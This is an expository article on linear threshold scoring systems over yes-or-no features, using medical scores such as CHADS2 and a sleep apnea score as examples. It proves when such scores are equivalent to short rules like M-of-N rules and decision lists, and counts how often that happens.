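# Sparse linear scores over yes-or-no features, and when they can be read as short rules

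## Scores, thresholds and rules over yes-or-no features

A scoring system lets a person make a prediction by hand. They go through a short list of conditions, add up a few whole-number points for the ones that hold, and compare the total with a cut-off. Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, trace such scores back to a 1928 model of parole violation and list present uses in medicine, criminal justice and lending. Some of these scores are equivalent to a short rule, such as "any two of these three conditions", but for others, any rule that gives the same predictions is much longer than the score.

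### A small score and its eight inputs

Suppose a clinic decides whom to invite for a heart check. It gives 2 points for being 60 or over, 2 points for smoking and 3 points for high blood pressure, and it invites anyone whose total is 4 or more. Three yes-or-no conditions allow eight kinds of patient (1 means the condition holds):

| 60 or over | Smoker | High blood pressure | Total | Invite? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
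| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | no |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | yes |

The clinic invites exactly the people with at least two of the three conditions. The extra point for high blood pressure never changes who is invited, so one point per condition and a threshold of 2 would give the same result.

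Each of the three conditions is a binary feature, an input that is either true (1) or false (0). A feature's points, or weight, are the number it adds to the total when it is true, and they can be negative. The threshold is the total at which the verdict changes from no to yes. A thresholded score with features x₁ to xₙ, points w₁ to wₙ and threshold t gives the verdict yes exactly when w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ t. Mathematicians call this a linear threshold function. Its model size is the number of features with non-zero points. Here that is three, and it would still be three if the clinic also recorded eye colour but gave it no points.

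Moving the clinic's threshold, with the points left alone, produces each of the common rule forms:

- AND, where every listed condition must hold. At a threshold of 7 the clinic invites only smokers of 60 or over who have high blood pressure.
- OR, where one condition is enough. At a threshold of 2 it invites anyone with any of the three.
- M-of-N, where at least M of N conditions must hold. The original threshold of 4 gives 2-of-3. (AND is N-of-N and OR is 1-of-N.)
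- A decision list, which a person reads from the top until a condition applies and settles the verdict. A threshold of 5 gives: no high blood pressure, no; 60 or over, yes; smoker, yes; otherwise no.
- An OR of ANDs, or disjunctive normal form, which lists alternatives that are each a set of conditions. A threshold of 3 gives: high blood pressure, or else smoking and being 60 or over.

Dehghani (2026), in *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina*, describes an early use of this kind of threshold, the 1943 model of the nerve cell by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, in which a cell fires when enough of its inputs are active. With two inputs, a threshold of two makes the cell an AND and a threshold of one makes it an OR. Dehghani also shows how to turn any table of yes-or-no verdicts into an OR of ANDs, by writing one AND for each row with a yes, matching that row exactly, and joining them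 with OR.

For the clinic, the recipe produces four ANDs of three conditions, which is more than necessary. A smoker aged 60 or over gets an invitation whatever their blood pressure, so those two facts form a sufficient set. A sufficient set, which logicians call a prime implicant, is a minimal group of feature values that fixes the verdict whatever the other features are. The clinic's yes verdicts have three sufficient sets, one for each pair of conditions, and the OR of those three pairs is the shortest OR of ANDs for this table.

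The recipe works on any table, so every thresholded score has an equivalent rule, meaning one that gives the same verdict on every input that can occur. A short equivalent rule may not exist, since the number of yes rows can double with each added feature.

Some very short rules cannot be written as a thresholded score. One is "exactly one of two conditions holds", which logicians call XOR. Dehghani proves this by contradiction. Each condition alone must give a yes, so each weight must reach the threshold t, which means w₁ ≥ t and w₂ ≥ t. When neither condition holds, the score is zero and the answer must be no, so t > 0. When both hold, the answer must also be no, so w₁ + w₂ < t. But the first two inequalities make w₁ + w₂ at least 2t, which is more than t when t is positive, so no weights and threshold can meet all four requirements. Of the sixteen possible yes-or-no functions of two features,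 only XOR and its opposite have no thresholded score.

### Turning numbers and categories into binary features

Most real inputs are not yes-or-no, so they have to be converted. *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* (2021) describes the usual conversions. A category gets one yes-or-no feature per value, which is called one-hot encoding, so blood group becomes four features of which exactly one is true. A number is compared with a series of cutoffs, so body mass index (BMI) might become "30 or over" and "40 or over". These conversions make the table wider, because one input can take up many columns.

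Columns made this way depend on one another. For example, anyone with a BMI over 40 also has one over 30. In a seizure dataset that Ustun and Rudin used, the frequency of a brain-wave pattern takes seven values, from 0 to 3 hertz in half-hertz steps. The table codes it as seven binary features, one for zero and six for "at least" each higher value. Seven binary features have 128 combinations, but only seven can occur here. The same dataset has one column for male and another for female. The doctors on that project asked for a score that used at most two frequency cutoffs per pattern, so that clinicians would have less to check, and never both sex columns.

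A rule can be equivalent to a score without matching it on combinations of features that cannot occur. *Supersparse Linear Integer Models for Optimized Medical Scoring Systems* (Ustun and Rudin, 2015) presents a screening score for sleep apnea, a disorder of breathing during sleep, built with a hospital sleep laboratory. The score gives 4 points for age 60 or over, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a BMI of 30 or over, 2 more for a BMI of 40 or over, and −6 for being female, and it predicts apnea when the total is above 1. A BMI of 42 earns 4 points because it meets both BMI conditions, and no patient can meet the second without the first.

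A woman starts at −6, so she needs 8 points from the other features to reach a yes. She gets them exactly when at least two of these hold: age 60 or over, hypertension, BMI of 40 or over. This is again a 2-of-3 rule, and it matches the score for every possible woman because anyone with a BMI of 40 or over also has a BMI of 30 or over. If the two BMI features could vary independently, the rule would be wrong for a woman of 60 who had the 40-or-over feature but not the 30-or-over one, since her total would be 4 + 2 − 6 = 0.

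The doctors on the project used this score to write a rule in words. For women, the rule requires a BMI of 40 or over and either hypertension or an age of 60 or over. It therefore misses women of 60 or over who have hypertension and a BMI under 40. These women score 2 if their BMI is under 30 and 4 if it is between 30 and 40, and the score predicts apnea in both cases. Even with only five features, it is easy to make mistakes when reading a rule off a score by eye.

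### Three meanings of "simple"

People call a score simple when it uses few features, when its points are small whole numbers, or when a short rule gives the same verdicts. None of these properties guarantees the others, but they are easy to confuse in the clinic's score because it has all three.

A score can have few features and small points but no short equivalent rule. For example, suppose features A, B, C, D and E are worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and the answer is yes at 8 points or more. The minimal sets of features that guarantee a yes are A with B, A with C, A with D and E, B with C and D, and B with C and E. An OR of ANDs needs all five alternatives, with thirteen mentions of conditions in total, so the score is more compact. The score is not equivalent to an M-of-N rule, because A and C together reach 8 points while B and C total only 7. It also can't be written as a decision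 list that tests one feature per line, because the first line would need a feature whose presence or absence alone determines the answer, and none does.

Small points do not limit the number of features either. A score that gives twenty features one point each, with a threshold of ten, has the smallest points possible and a model size of twenty. The length of the rule depends on which forms are allowed. It is short as an M-of-N rule, "at least ten of these twenty", but as an OR of ANDs it has 184,756 alternatives, one for each way of choosing ten features from twenty.

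A short rule does not imply small points either. For example, a decision list might check ten conditions in order: if the first fails, no; if the second holds, yes; if the third fails, no; if the fourth holds, yes; and so on to the tenth, with no as the default. It fits on ten lines. For a thresholded score to give the same answers, the first condition must outweigh the third to the tenth combined, the second must outweigh the fourth to the tenth combined, and so on. The smallest whole-number points that meet these requirements are 55, 34, 21, 13, 8, 5, 3, 2, 1 and 1.

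A score can have few features and a short rule even when its points are hard to add mentally. Points of 137, 212 and 95 with a threshold of 230 again give 2-of-3. Statistical software tends to produce such numbers, usually with decimals. Ustun and Rudin argue that small whole numbers make it easier to list the conditions that push a total over the threshold. They do make listing more convenient, but the list can still be long.

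The points in a score can be simplified to different degrees. An example in *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) starts from a formula for credit-card default with three inputs (credit utilisation, months in employment and age) whose fitted exponents have magnitudes 1.4, 0.9 and 0.4. Rescaling these so that the largest becomes 5, then rounding, gives points of 5, 3 and 1. A tally simplifies further by setting every point to 1. If each input is a yes-or-no condition, the 5-3-1 score gives all eight combinations a different total, while the tally has only four totals, from 0 to 3. The tally loses little when the original magnitudes are close to each other, but it can lose a lot when one of them dominates. In this example, with a threshold of 5, the decision from the 5-3-1 score depends only on the first condition, and no threshold on the tally can reproduce that.

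### A verdict or a probability

So far the total has mattered only through the side of the threshold on which it falls. Many scores in use also attach a probability to each total, and such a scoring system is a risk score. CHADS₂, a stroke score for people with the irregular heart rhythm called atrial fibrillation, is a standard example. It gives one point each for congestive heart failure, hypertension, age 75 or over and diabetes, and two for an earlier stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain). Gage, Waterman, Shannon and colleagues (2001), in *Validation of clinical classification schemes for predicting stroke*, measured how often stroke followed at each total among patients who were not taking drugs against clotting:

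| CHADS₂ total | Strokes per 100 patient-years | Verdict at a threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | no |
| 1 | 2.8 | no |
| 2 | 4.0 | yes |
| 3 | 5.9 | yes |
| 4 | 8.5 | yes |
| 5 | 12.5 | yes |
| 6 | 18.2 | yes |

The last column reflects the use of the score to make a yes-or-no decision. UC San Diego Health's *Stroke Risk Assessment (CHADS2, CHA2DS2-VASc)* recommends an oral anticoagulant at a total of 2 or more. A short rule selects exactly the same patients: those who have had a stroke or transient ischemic attack, and those with at least two of the other four conditions.

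The rule discards the middle column, though. It gives a yes to patients at both 2 and 6, whose stroke rates are 4.0 and 18.2. (The 18.2 is a rough estimate, since the whole study recorded only 94 strokes, and its 95% interval runs from 10.5 to 27.4.) A doctor weighing stroke against the danger of bleeding may well want to tell these patients apart. Recovering the total from rules alone would take six of them, one for each threshold from 1 to 6, and the score is shorter than that. A risk score also lets its users choose the threshold later, whereas a single rule has the threshold built in.

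A feature can affect the estimated probability without affecting the verdict at a given threshold. Ustun and Rudin trained a four-feature risk score for seizures in intensive care and found that "total of 2 or more" is equivalent to an OR of three findings on the brain recording. The fourth feature never changes whether the total reaches 2, but it does change the total and therefore the estimated risk.

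### Where the points come from

Many widely used medical scores were designed without a search for the most accurate set of points. Ustun and Rudin describe CHADS₂ as the work of a panel of experts who agreed on its points, whereas Gage and colleagues say they combined two existing classification schemes and assigned one or two points to each condition. In both accounts, patient data were used afterwards to test the score. On records of 1,733 Medicare patients, CHADS₂ reached a c statistic of 0.82, against 0.68 and 0.74 for the two older schemes. The c statistic is roughly the chance that, of two patients, the one who goes on to have a stroke has the higher score, so guessing would give 0.5.

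SAPS II estimates the risk of dying in hospital after admission to intensive care. Le Gall, Lemeshow and Saulnier (1993), in *A new Simplified Acute Physiology Score (SAPS II)*, used data on 13,152 patients from 137 intensive care units in 12 countries, building the score on 65% of them and checking it on the rest. The score has 17 variables, each divided into ranges. Its points come from a logistic regression, which fits a weight, or coefficient, for each input to predict a probability. The team multiplied the coefficient for each range by ten and rounded to the nearest whole number, so a coefficient of 0.74 would become 7 points. On the patients held back for checking, the area under the ROC curve, which is on the same scale as the c statistic, was 0.86.

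Other developers give every feature the same weight. For the TIMI score, which covers patients with unstable heart disease, the team began with twelve yes-or-no characteristics, removed the weak ones with a series of significance tests, and counted how many of the remaining ones a patient had. Ustun and Rudin criticise this procedure because it selects features and sets points in separate steps, none of which optimises the accuracy of the final risk estimates. However, when every feature is worth one point, any threshold on the total gives an M-of-N rule without a further search.

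## Proofs about which scores equal a short rule

Checking whether a score with unequal points equals a short rule requires a calculation. For the common rule forms, the calculation uses only the sorted points and the threshold, and a person can usually do it on paper.

### Putting a score into standard form

Many sets of weights and thresholds give the same verdicts. Multiplying every weight and the threshold by the same positive number changes no verdict. The threshold can also sit anywhere above the highest total that gets a no, up to and including the lowest total that gets a yes. A single weight can also vary within a range. In the heart-check score (2 points for age, 2 for smoking, 3 for high blood pressure, threshold 4), high blood pressure could be worth anything from 2 up to but not including 4, and the same people would get invitations.

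*Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval* (Xie, 2026) treats a score's weights and threshold as the coordinates of a point in space. Each possible input cuts this space in two, with the points that give the input a yes on one side and the points that give it a no on the other. Two points give the same verdict on every input exactly when no cut separates them, so each region between the cuts corresponds to one table of verdicts. With three features there are eight cuts and 104 regions, according to *A000609 as a simple table* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. The other 152 of the 256 possible verdict tables on three features cannot be produced by any thresholded score.

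A table has a score if some weights make the total reach the threshold in every yes row and fall short of it in every no row. Each row therefore gives one inequality. Levin (2026) points out in *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* that linear programming either finds weights that satisfy all the inequalities or proves that none exist.

Negative points are easy to remove. If a feature x has weight −a, then −a·x equals −a + a·(1 − x), and 1 − x is the feature "not x". So the score makes the same predictions if "not x" replaces x with +a points and the threshold rises by a. In the sleep apnea score, being female is worth −6 and the score predicts apnea at a total of 2 or more. After the change, not being female is worth 6 and the threshold is 8. The points, from largest to smallest, are 6, 4, 4, 2 and 2.

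From here on, all weights are positive and sorted from largest to smallest, w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ. W is their sum and T is the threshold, with 0 < T ≤ W because otherwise everyone gets the same verdict.

### Tests for OR, AND and M-of-N

A score equals an M-of-N rule over all its features exactly when the M smallest weights sum to at least T and the M − 1 largest sum to less than T. Any M weights sum to at least as much as the M smallest, so if those reach T, every group of M features does. Any M − 1 weights sum to at most as much as the M − 1 largest, so if those fall short, M − 1 features are never enough. Both conditions are necessary because an M-of-N rule must return yes when only the M features with the smallest weights are present, and no when only the M − 1 features with the largest weights are present.

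Other common forms are special cases or close relatives:

- OR: the smallest weight reaches T.
- AND: the total without the smallest weight falls short of T.
- One feature decides: the largest weight reaches T alone, and all the others together do not.

A score can equal an M-of-N rule for only one value of M, which is the number of weights needed to reach the threshold T when adding from the smallest up. With weights of 95, 137 and 212 points and a threshold of 230, the two smallest weights sum to 232 and the largest alone falls short, so the rule is 2-of-3. At a threshold of 233, only 3 points higher, the two smallest weights are no longer enough, and the rule becomes "the 212-point feature and at least one of the others".

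*On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an artificial neuron that outputs 1 when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C is at least 0.52. In standard form, "not C" has weight 1.05 and the threshold is 0.52 + 1.05 = 1.57. The two smallest weights, 0.95 and 1.05, add up to 2.00, so any two conditions reach the threshold. The largest weight, 1.15, is below it, so no single condition does. The neuron is therefore 2-of-3 over A, B and not-C.

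Shi and colleagues write the same function as a logical sentence: either C is false and at least one of A and B is true, or C is true and both A and B are. The original threshold of 0.52 could be anything above 0.10 and up to 0.95 without changing any output. The decimals in this neuron affect its output only by making it require at least two of three conditions: A is true, B is true, and C is false.

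These tests assume that every combination of features can occur. If some combinations are impossible, a score that passes still equals the rule, but a score that fails may also equal it on the combinations that can occur.

### The test for a decision list

A decision list can open with a feature only if one of that feature's values settles the verdict by itself. With positive points this happens in two ways. A feature's presence forces a yes when its own points reach T. Its absence forces a no when all the other points together fall short of T. If any feature can do either of these, the one with the largest weight can too, so it is the only one to check. The test goes like this:

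1. If w₁ ≥ T, write the line "if this feature holds, yes". Delete the feature and keep T.
2. If W − w₁ < T, write the line "if this feature does not hold, no". Delete the feature and lower T by w₁.
3. If neither is true, stop. No decision list exists.
4. Otherwise repeat with the remaining features, until the points left over can no longer affect the verdict.

If the procedure stops at step 3, no decision list equals the score. Fixing a feature in a decision list always leaves a shorter decision list, so if the whole score equaled one, the remaining score would too. The first line of that list would need a feature that settles the verdict, but no such feature remains at step 3.

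At a threshold of 5, the heart-check score is equivalent to the list "no high blood pressure, no; 60 or over, yes; smoker, yes; otherwise no". High blood pressure has the most points, 3, but that is not enough for a yes on its own. Without it, a patient can score at most 4, so the answer is no. With it, a patient needs 2 more points, and being 60 or over or being a smoker each adds 2, so either one gives a yes.

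The decision-list test stops partway through the stroke score CHADS₂ at its usual threshold of 2. An earlier stroke or transient ischaemic attack is worth 2 points, which forces a yes. The four remaining features are worth 1 point each, so none of them settles the answer alone, and the test stops. But these four features pass the M-of-N test as 2-of-4. The score therefore equals one decision-list line followed by an M-of-N rule, which is still short. When the decision-list test stops, it is worth running the M-of-N test on the remaining features.

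*Linear read-once and related Boolean functions* (Lozin, Razgon and colleagues, 2018) proves that the scores with a decision list are exactly those that have a rule, built from AND, OR and NOT, in which each feature appears at most once. It also proves that if a score has no such rule, some of its features can be fixed so that one chief feature and at least two others remain, and the verdict is yes if the chief feature holds with at least one of the others, or if all the others hold. Some features may appear negated. With two others, this is 2-of-3. CHADS₂ at a threshold of 3 contains the case with three others. For patients without diabetes, the verdict is yes if they have had a stroke and have any one of the three remaining conditions, or if they have all three.

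### Features that never change a verdict

A feature can have non-zero points and still make no difference. A feature worth w points matters only if some group of the other features totals at least T − w but less than T, so that adding w brings the total to T or above.

Suppose four features are worth 5, 4, 4 and 1 points and the threshold is 8. The last feature matters only if the others can total exactly 7. Their possible totals are 0, 4, 5, 8, 9 and 13, so the last feature never changes the result, and the score is equivalent to requiring at least two of the other three. At a threshold of 10, the last feature matters because the others can total 9.

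Irrelevant features always have the smallest weights. If a feature can change the verdict in some situation, then a feature with a larger weight can change it too, either in the same situation or after the two swap places. The M-of-N test can therefore be generalized to allow for irrelevant features by considering only the k features with the largest weights. The score equals M-of-k over these features exactly when the M smallest of their weights sum to at least T, and the M − 1 largest plus all the remaining features' weights sum to less than T.

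The sleep apnea score for women shows why this is useful. Its four remaining features are worth 4, 4, 2 and 2, with a threshold of 8. They fail the plain test because it takes three of the smallest weights to reach 8, but only two of the largest. The failure comes from the overlapping BMI features, which can be recoded as "40 or over", worth 4, and "30 to under 40", worth 2. Three features are then worth 4. Any two of them reach 8, but one of them plus the feature worth 2 makes only 6, so that feature can be dropped and the rule is 2-of-3. The recoding doesn't change the score of any possible woman, but the score now passes the test.

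A weighted vote is a thresholded score whose features are voters, so researchers on voting have long studied the same question. *Complexity of comparison of influence of players in simple games* (2008) defines a dummy as a voter whose departure never turns a winning group into a losing one, and a dictator as a voter who alone determines every result. It proves that a voter is a dummy exactly when no minimal winning group contains them. A feature of a score is therefore irrelevant exactly when it appears in none of the sufficient sets.

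Finding irrelevant features is hard in general because it includes the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up exactly to a target. We can express this problem as a score by using the numbers as points, adding one feature worth 1 point, and setting the threshold one above the target. The added feature matters exactly when some of the numbers add up to the target. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, prove that checking whether a chosen set of features always settles a linear score's verdict is coNP-complete. No method can therefore do this check quickly for every score unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

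The difficulty comes from large point values. When the points are small, a person or program can list every total the other features can reach, adding one feature at a time. For ten features whose points add up to 100, this takes about a thousand additions. The same idea can be used to compute a score's full rule as a decision diagram.

Explaining one person's verdict is easy, however large the points are. A yes can be explained by taking the features that hold for this person, largest weight first, until their points reach T. A no can be explained by taking the features that do not hold, again largest first, until the points still available fall short of T. Both methods give a smallest possible explanation for that case. Describing a linear score as a whole can be hard, however. Bassan and colleagues find the opposite pattern for decision trees, where the smallest set of features that settles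 every case can be found quickly, but the smallest set for a single case is hard to find.

### Majority of nine

Suppose the verdict is yes when at least five of nine conditions hold. This takes one line as an M-of-N rule, and as a score it takes 1 point for each condition and a threshold of 5. As an OR of ANDs it needs 126 alternatives, one for every way of choosing five conditions from nine.

An OR of ANDs equivalent to "at least five of these nine conditions hold" needs at least 126 ANDs, one for each group of five conditions. If exactly five conditions hold, some AND in the rule must accept the input. That AND can require some of the five to be true and some of the other four to be false. If we switch off every condition that the AND does not require to be true, it still accepts the input, so at least five conditions must still hold. The AND must therefore require all five, which means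 that no other group of five can share it. By the same argument, "at least ten of these twenty" needs at least 184,756 ANDs.

### How many scores have a short rule

The proofs so far concern one score at a time, but counting shows how many scores pass the tests. Sloane's *Threshold functions of exactly n variables* lists how many thresholded scores depend on all n features, treating scores that always give the same verdict as one. *Nested Canalyzing, Unate Cascade, and Polynomial Functions*, by Jarrah, Raposa and Laubenbacher, gives the corresponding numbers for decision lists, which biologists call nested canalyzing functions and use to model how genes switch each other on and off. There are n·2ⁿ M-of-N rules, because each of the n features can appear as it is or negated, and M can be anything from 1 to n.

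| Features | Different scores | Decision lists | M-of-N rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 72 | 64 | 24 |
| 4 | 1,536 | 736 | 64 |
| 5 | 86,080 | 10,624 | 160 |
| 6 | 14,487,040 | 183,936 | 384 |
| 7 | 8,274,797,440 | 3,715,072 | 896 |
| 8 | 17,494,930,604,032 | 85,755,392 | 2,048 |

The last two columns both include AND and OR. With three features, the only scores that can't be written as decision lists are the eight versions of 2-of-3, so every score has one of the short forms. With four features, exactly half of the scores have one. These 768 scores are 736 decision lists and 32 M-of-N rules other than AND and OR. With eight features, about one score in 200,000 has a short form.

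The gap keeps widening as the number of features grows. Xie proves that for large n, the number of thresholded scores on up to n features approaches twice the number of ways to choose n items from 2ⁿ − 1. The base-2 logarithm of that formula is n² − log₂(n!) + 1, so the count is roughly 2 to the power n². Mathematicians have known since the early 1960s that the count could not be much larger than this, but earlier lower bounds were exponentially smaller. The formula is inaccurate for small n, giving about 45 times the true count at eight features.

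By comparison, an M-of-N rule on up to n features can include each feature as it is, negate it or leave it out, and M has at most n possible values, so there are fewer than n·3ⁿ such rules. A decision list is fixed by an order for the features and a few yes-or-no choices per line, so the logarithm of the number of decision lists grows only like n log n. Both counts become a negligible fraction of 2 to the power n² as n grows.

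The counting argument gives a weaker lower bound for rules that mix AND and OR freely. There are fewer than (16n)ᴸ formulas with L mentions of features, so most scores need at least about n²/log₂(16n) mentions. For twenty features this is only around forty, twice the number of points in the score. The very long rules, such as the one for majority of nine, are long because they must be written as an OR of ANDs.

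These counts also treat every set of verdicts as equally likely. People who design scores by hand use few features and prefer equal or nearly equal points, so scores in use should have short rules far more often than the table suggests.

Some rules cannot be written as a score with weights and a threshold. Ersek Uyanık (2023), in *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model*, checked every rule on up to six features in which meeting more conditions can never turn a yes into a no. All such rules on three or fewer features can be written as scores, as can 150 of 168 on four, 3,287 of 7,581 on five, and 244,158 of 7,828,354 (about 3%) on six.

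One of the smallest exceptions is "A and B, or C and D". If it had a score, the pairs A with B and C with D would each reach T, so the four weights would total at least 2T. But A with C and B with D must each fall short of T, so the same four weights would total less than 2T. Lozin and colleagues quote a theorem that an argument of this kind exists for every rule without a score. A rule has no score exactly when some collection of yes inputs and an equally large collection of no inputs, with repeats allowed, have each feature true the same number of times.

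### Scores that need enormous points

When a decision list's verdicts alternate between no and yes, the weights needed to write it as a score grow like the Fibonacci numbers, where each number is the sum of the two before it. The largest weight is 55 for a list of ten lines, 6,765 for twenty and 832,040 for thirty. Weights this large are impractical to add by hand, even though the list itself is still easy to read.

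This is typical of scores on many features. Suppose every weight is a whole number between −K and K. Each of the n weights then has 2K + 1 possible values, and at most 2nK + 2 thresholds make a difference, so these weights can express at most (2K + 1)ⁿ(2nK + 2) different thresholded scores. That limit is far below the count from Xie's formula unless K is at least about 2ⁿ/(2n). So for large n, almost every thresholded score needs at least one weight of that size, which is about 26,000 for twenty features.

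Therefore, rounding the points of an arbitrary twenty-feature score to single digits will almost always change its verdict on some inputs. This may not affect many real people, since most of the million or so possible combinations of features may never occur.

### A large margin forces few features

The margin is the smallest distance between any input's score and the threshold, relative to the size of the weights. Elser and Lal (2026) prove in *Learning with Boolean threshold functions* that a large margin is possible only when few features matter.

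In this form, each feature is +1 when true and −1 when false, and the verdict is the sign of the total. A score can be converted by keeping its weights, setting the threshold T halfway between the highest total that gives a no and the lowest that gives a yes, and adding an input that is always +1 with weight W − 2T, where W is the sum of the original weights. The margin μ is the smallest distance of any total from zero. The relative margin is μ divided by the length of the weight vector, ‖w‖ = √(w₁² + … + wₘ²), where m counts the inputs, including the constant one if its weight is not zero.

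The heart-check score with points 1, 1 and 1 has W = 3 and a halfway threshold of 1.5, so the extra input gets weight 0. The possible totals are ±1 and ±3, and the relative margin is 1/√3, about 0.58. The original points 2, 2 and 3 give the same verdicts, but the positive total closest to 0 is 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, so the relative margin is only 1/√17, about 0.24.

The theorem is that if all m inputs are relevant, the relative margin is at most 1/√m, with equality only when m is odd and all the weights are the same size.

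The margin is at most a, the size of the smallest weight. Because the input with that weight is relevant, there is a setting of the other inputs in which flipping it changes the verdict. Let r be the total contribution of the other inputs in that setting. Then r + a and r − a have opposite signs, so |r| < a. One of these two totals is at distance a − |r| from zero, so the margin is at most a.

Every weight has size at least a, so ‖w‖² ≥ m·a² ≥ m·μ², and therefore μ/‖w‖ ≤ 1/√m. Equality requires every weight to have size a. It also requires m to be odd, because with an even number of equal weights, half can be positive and half negative, which gives a total of zero and no verdict. When m is odd, equal weights reach the limit, because the totals closest to zero are +a and −a.

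This still holds when some inputs are irrelevant. Flipping those inputs never changes the sign, even when they all oppose the rest, so removing their weights can't bring the total nearest zero any closer to it. It also shortens the weight vector, so the relative margin can't fall. A score with a relative margin of at least 1/√σ therefore has at most σ relevant inputs, whatever its model size. Elser and Lal require such a margin when training networks, but the guarantee covers a unit only if the training data contain every combination of its relevant inputs.

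The bound also limits which rules are possible. With the weights scaled so that the margin is 1, a rule qualifies for a given σ when the sum of its squared weights is no more than σ. The types up to σ = 9 are:

| Smallest σ | Weights | Rule on all inputs | Rules when one input is constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | copy one feature | none |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 2-of-3 | AND or OR of two |
| 5 | five 1s | 3-of-5 | 2-of-4, 3-of-4 |
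| 7 | seven 1s | 4-of-7 | 3-of-6, 4-of-6 |
| 7 | 2, 1, 1, 1 | the first with any other, or all three others | AND or OR of three; A and (B or C); A or (B and C) |
| 9 | nine 1s | 5-of-9 | 4-of-8, 5-of-8 |
| 9 | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | the first with any two others, or any four others | 2-of-5, 4-of-5, CHADS₂ at thresholds 3 and 4 |

Features may be negated everywhere. Elser and Lal present their list for σ = 9 as complete, but it leaves out the last row, whose squared weights also add up to 4 + 5 = 9.

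A large margin guarantees few features, but the converse is false. An AND of n conditions needs n weights of 1 and a constant of n − 1, so its σ is n + (n − 1)². This is 3 for two conditions, 7 for three and 13 for four, so a limit of 9 on σ rules out an AND of four conditions but allows 5-of-9. Elser and Lal give a function of nine inputs whose best weights are half of 29, 25, 19, 15, 12, 8, 8, 3 and 3. It needs a σ of at least 585.5, while the majority of nine inputs needs 9.

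The margin can also be scaled by dividing it by the sum of the weights, including the constant. Van den Nest (2018), in *Quantum matchgate computations and linear threshold gates*, uses this version to study what a restricted kind of quantum circuit can compute. He shows that a score with a margin above one half depends on at most one feature, and that the majority of an odd number n of features has a margin of 1/n. The first result also follows from the step about the smallest weight. If two features are relevant, each has a weight at least as large as the margin, so the margin is at most half the sum. Van den Nest also proves that, as the number of features grows, a family of scores can be written with whole-number points of polynomial size exactly when its margins shrink no faster than the inverse of a polynomial.

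### Several cut-offs make several nested rules

Each of the six possible cut-offs on CHADS₂ gives a different rule:

| Yes at a total of | Equivalent rule |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | any of the five conditions |
| 2 or more | earlier stroke, or any two of the other four |
| 3 or more | earlier stroke and any one other, or any three of the other four |
| 4 or more | earlier stroke and any two others, or all of the other four |
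| 5 or more | earlier stroke and any three others |
| 6 | all five conditions |

The rules are nested, so everyone who gets a yes in one row also gets a yes in all the rows above it. If a hospital sorted patients into low, medium and high risk with cut-offs at 1 and 3, it would be using two of these rules together. Only the first and last rows have a decision list that tests one condition per line, and only they are M-of-N rules over all five conditions.

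A score has one distinct cut-off for each possible total above the lowest, so n features with equal points give n cut-offs. Every cut-off gives an M-of-N rule over all the features if and only if the features have equal points. If one feature has more points than another, a cut-off equal to the larger number of points gives a yes when only the feature with more points is present and a no when only the other is. No M-of-N rule over all the features can do this.

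Points of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 are at the other extreme. All 32 combinations have different totals, so there are 31 nested rules. Each can be written as a decision list. The largest remaining weight always exceeds the sum of the rest, so either its presence or its absence settles the verdict. Any single cut-off is easy to state as a rule, but replacing the whole score with rules would take 31 lists.

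## Checking published scores for a simpler rule

The pencil tests for OR, AND, M-of-N and decision lists detect only pure forms, so they miss short rules that mix forms, such as the one for CHADS₂ at its usual threshold. Two exact methods find the rule whatever its form. A decision diagram covers every possible input at once, and a list of sufficient sets covers one person at a time.

### Following the running total

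A decision diagram is a flowchart that asks about one feature at a time until it reaches a decision. Without merging, its width would double with each question. But if two patients reach the same question with the same running total, the same answers from there on give them the same result, so they can share the rest of the flowchart. Shi and colleagues build the diagram this way, with one node (a question) for each combination of a feature and a running total that the earlier features can produce.

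When all the points are positive whole numbers, a branch ends as soon as its total reaches the threshold T. Only branches with totals from 0 to T − 1 continue, so n features need at most n·T nodes. The bound in Shi and colleagues' paper, which also allows negative points, is of order n(W + T), where W is the sum of the points' absolute values.

Merging helps a lot with a majority of nine conditions. The diagram has 25 nodes, one for each combination of zero to four conditions found true and zero to four found false, whereas the OR of ANDs needs 126 alternatives. For "at least ten of these twenty", the diagram has 110 nodes and the OR of ANDs has 184,756 alternatives. A diagram with 110 nodes is hard for a person to read, but a computer can check it instantly.

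If the points are long decimals, few branches reach equal totals. Even so, an algorithm that Chan and Darwiche published in 2003 keeps the diagram to the order of 2 to the power n/2 nodes for n features. After k questions there are at most 2ᵏ running totals. The remaining n − k features can add at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ different amounts, so the running totals fall into at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ + 1 groups, each with the same future verdicts. The diagram needs only one node per group, so the smaller of these two counts limits the nodes at each stage, and that limit is largest about halfway through. Twenty features therefore need at most about 3,000 nodes. For fifty features the limit is about 100 million, or 22,500 if the points are single digits.

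*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) proves that building the diagram is NP-hard for a class of classifiers equivalent to thresholded scores, so a method that is much faster on every score is unlikely to exist. Rounding the weights makes the problem much easier. Shi and colleagues trained a single threshold unit, that is, a score with 256 features, to tell handwritten 0s from 1s in images of 256 black-or-white pixels. Averaged over ten training runs, test accuracy was about 97.8% with one digit of precision in the weights and 98.6% with two. The diagram grew exponentially with the number of digits, and at five digits all ten runs ran out of memory.

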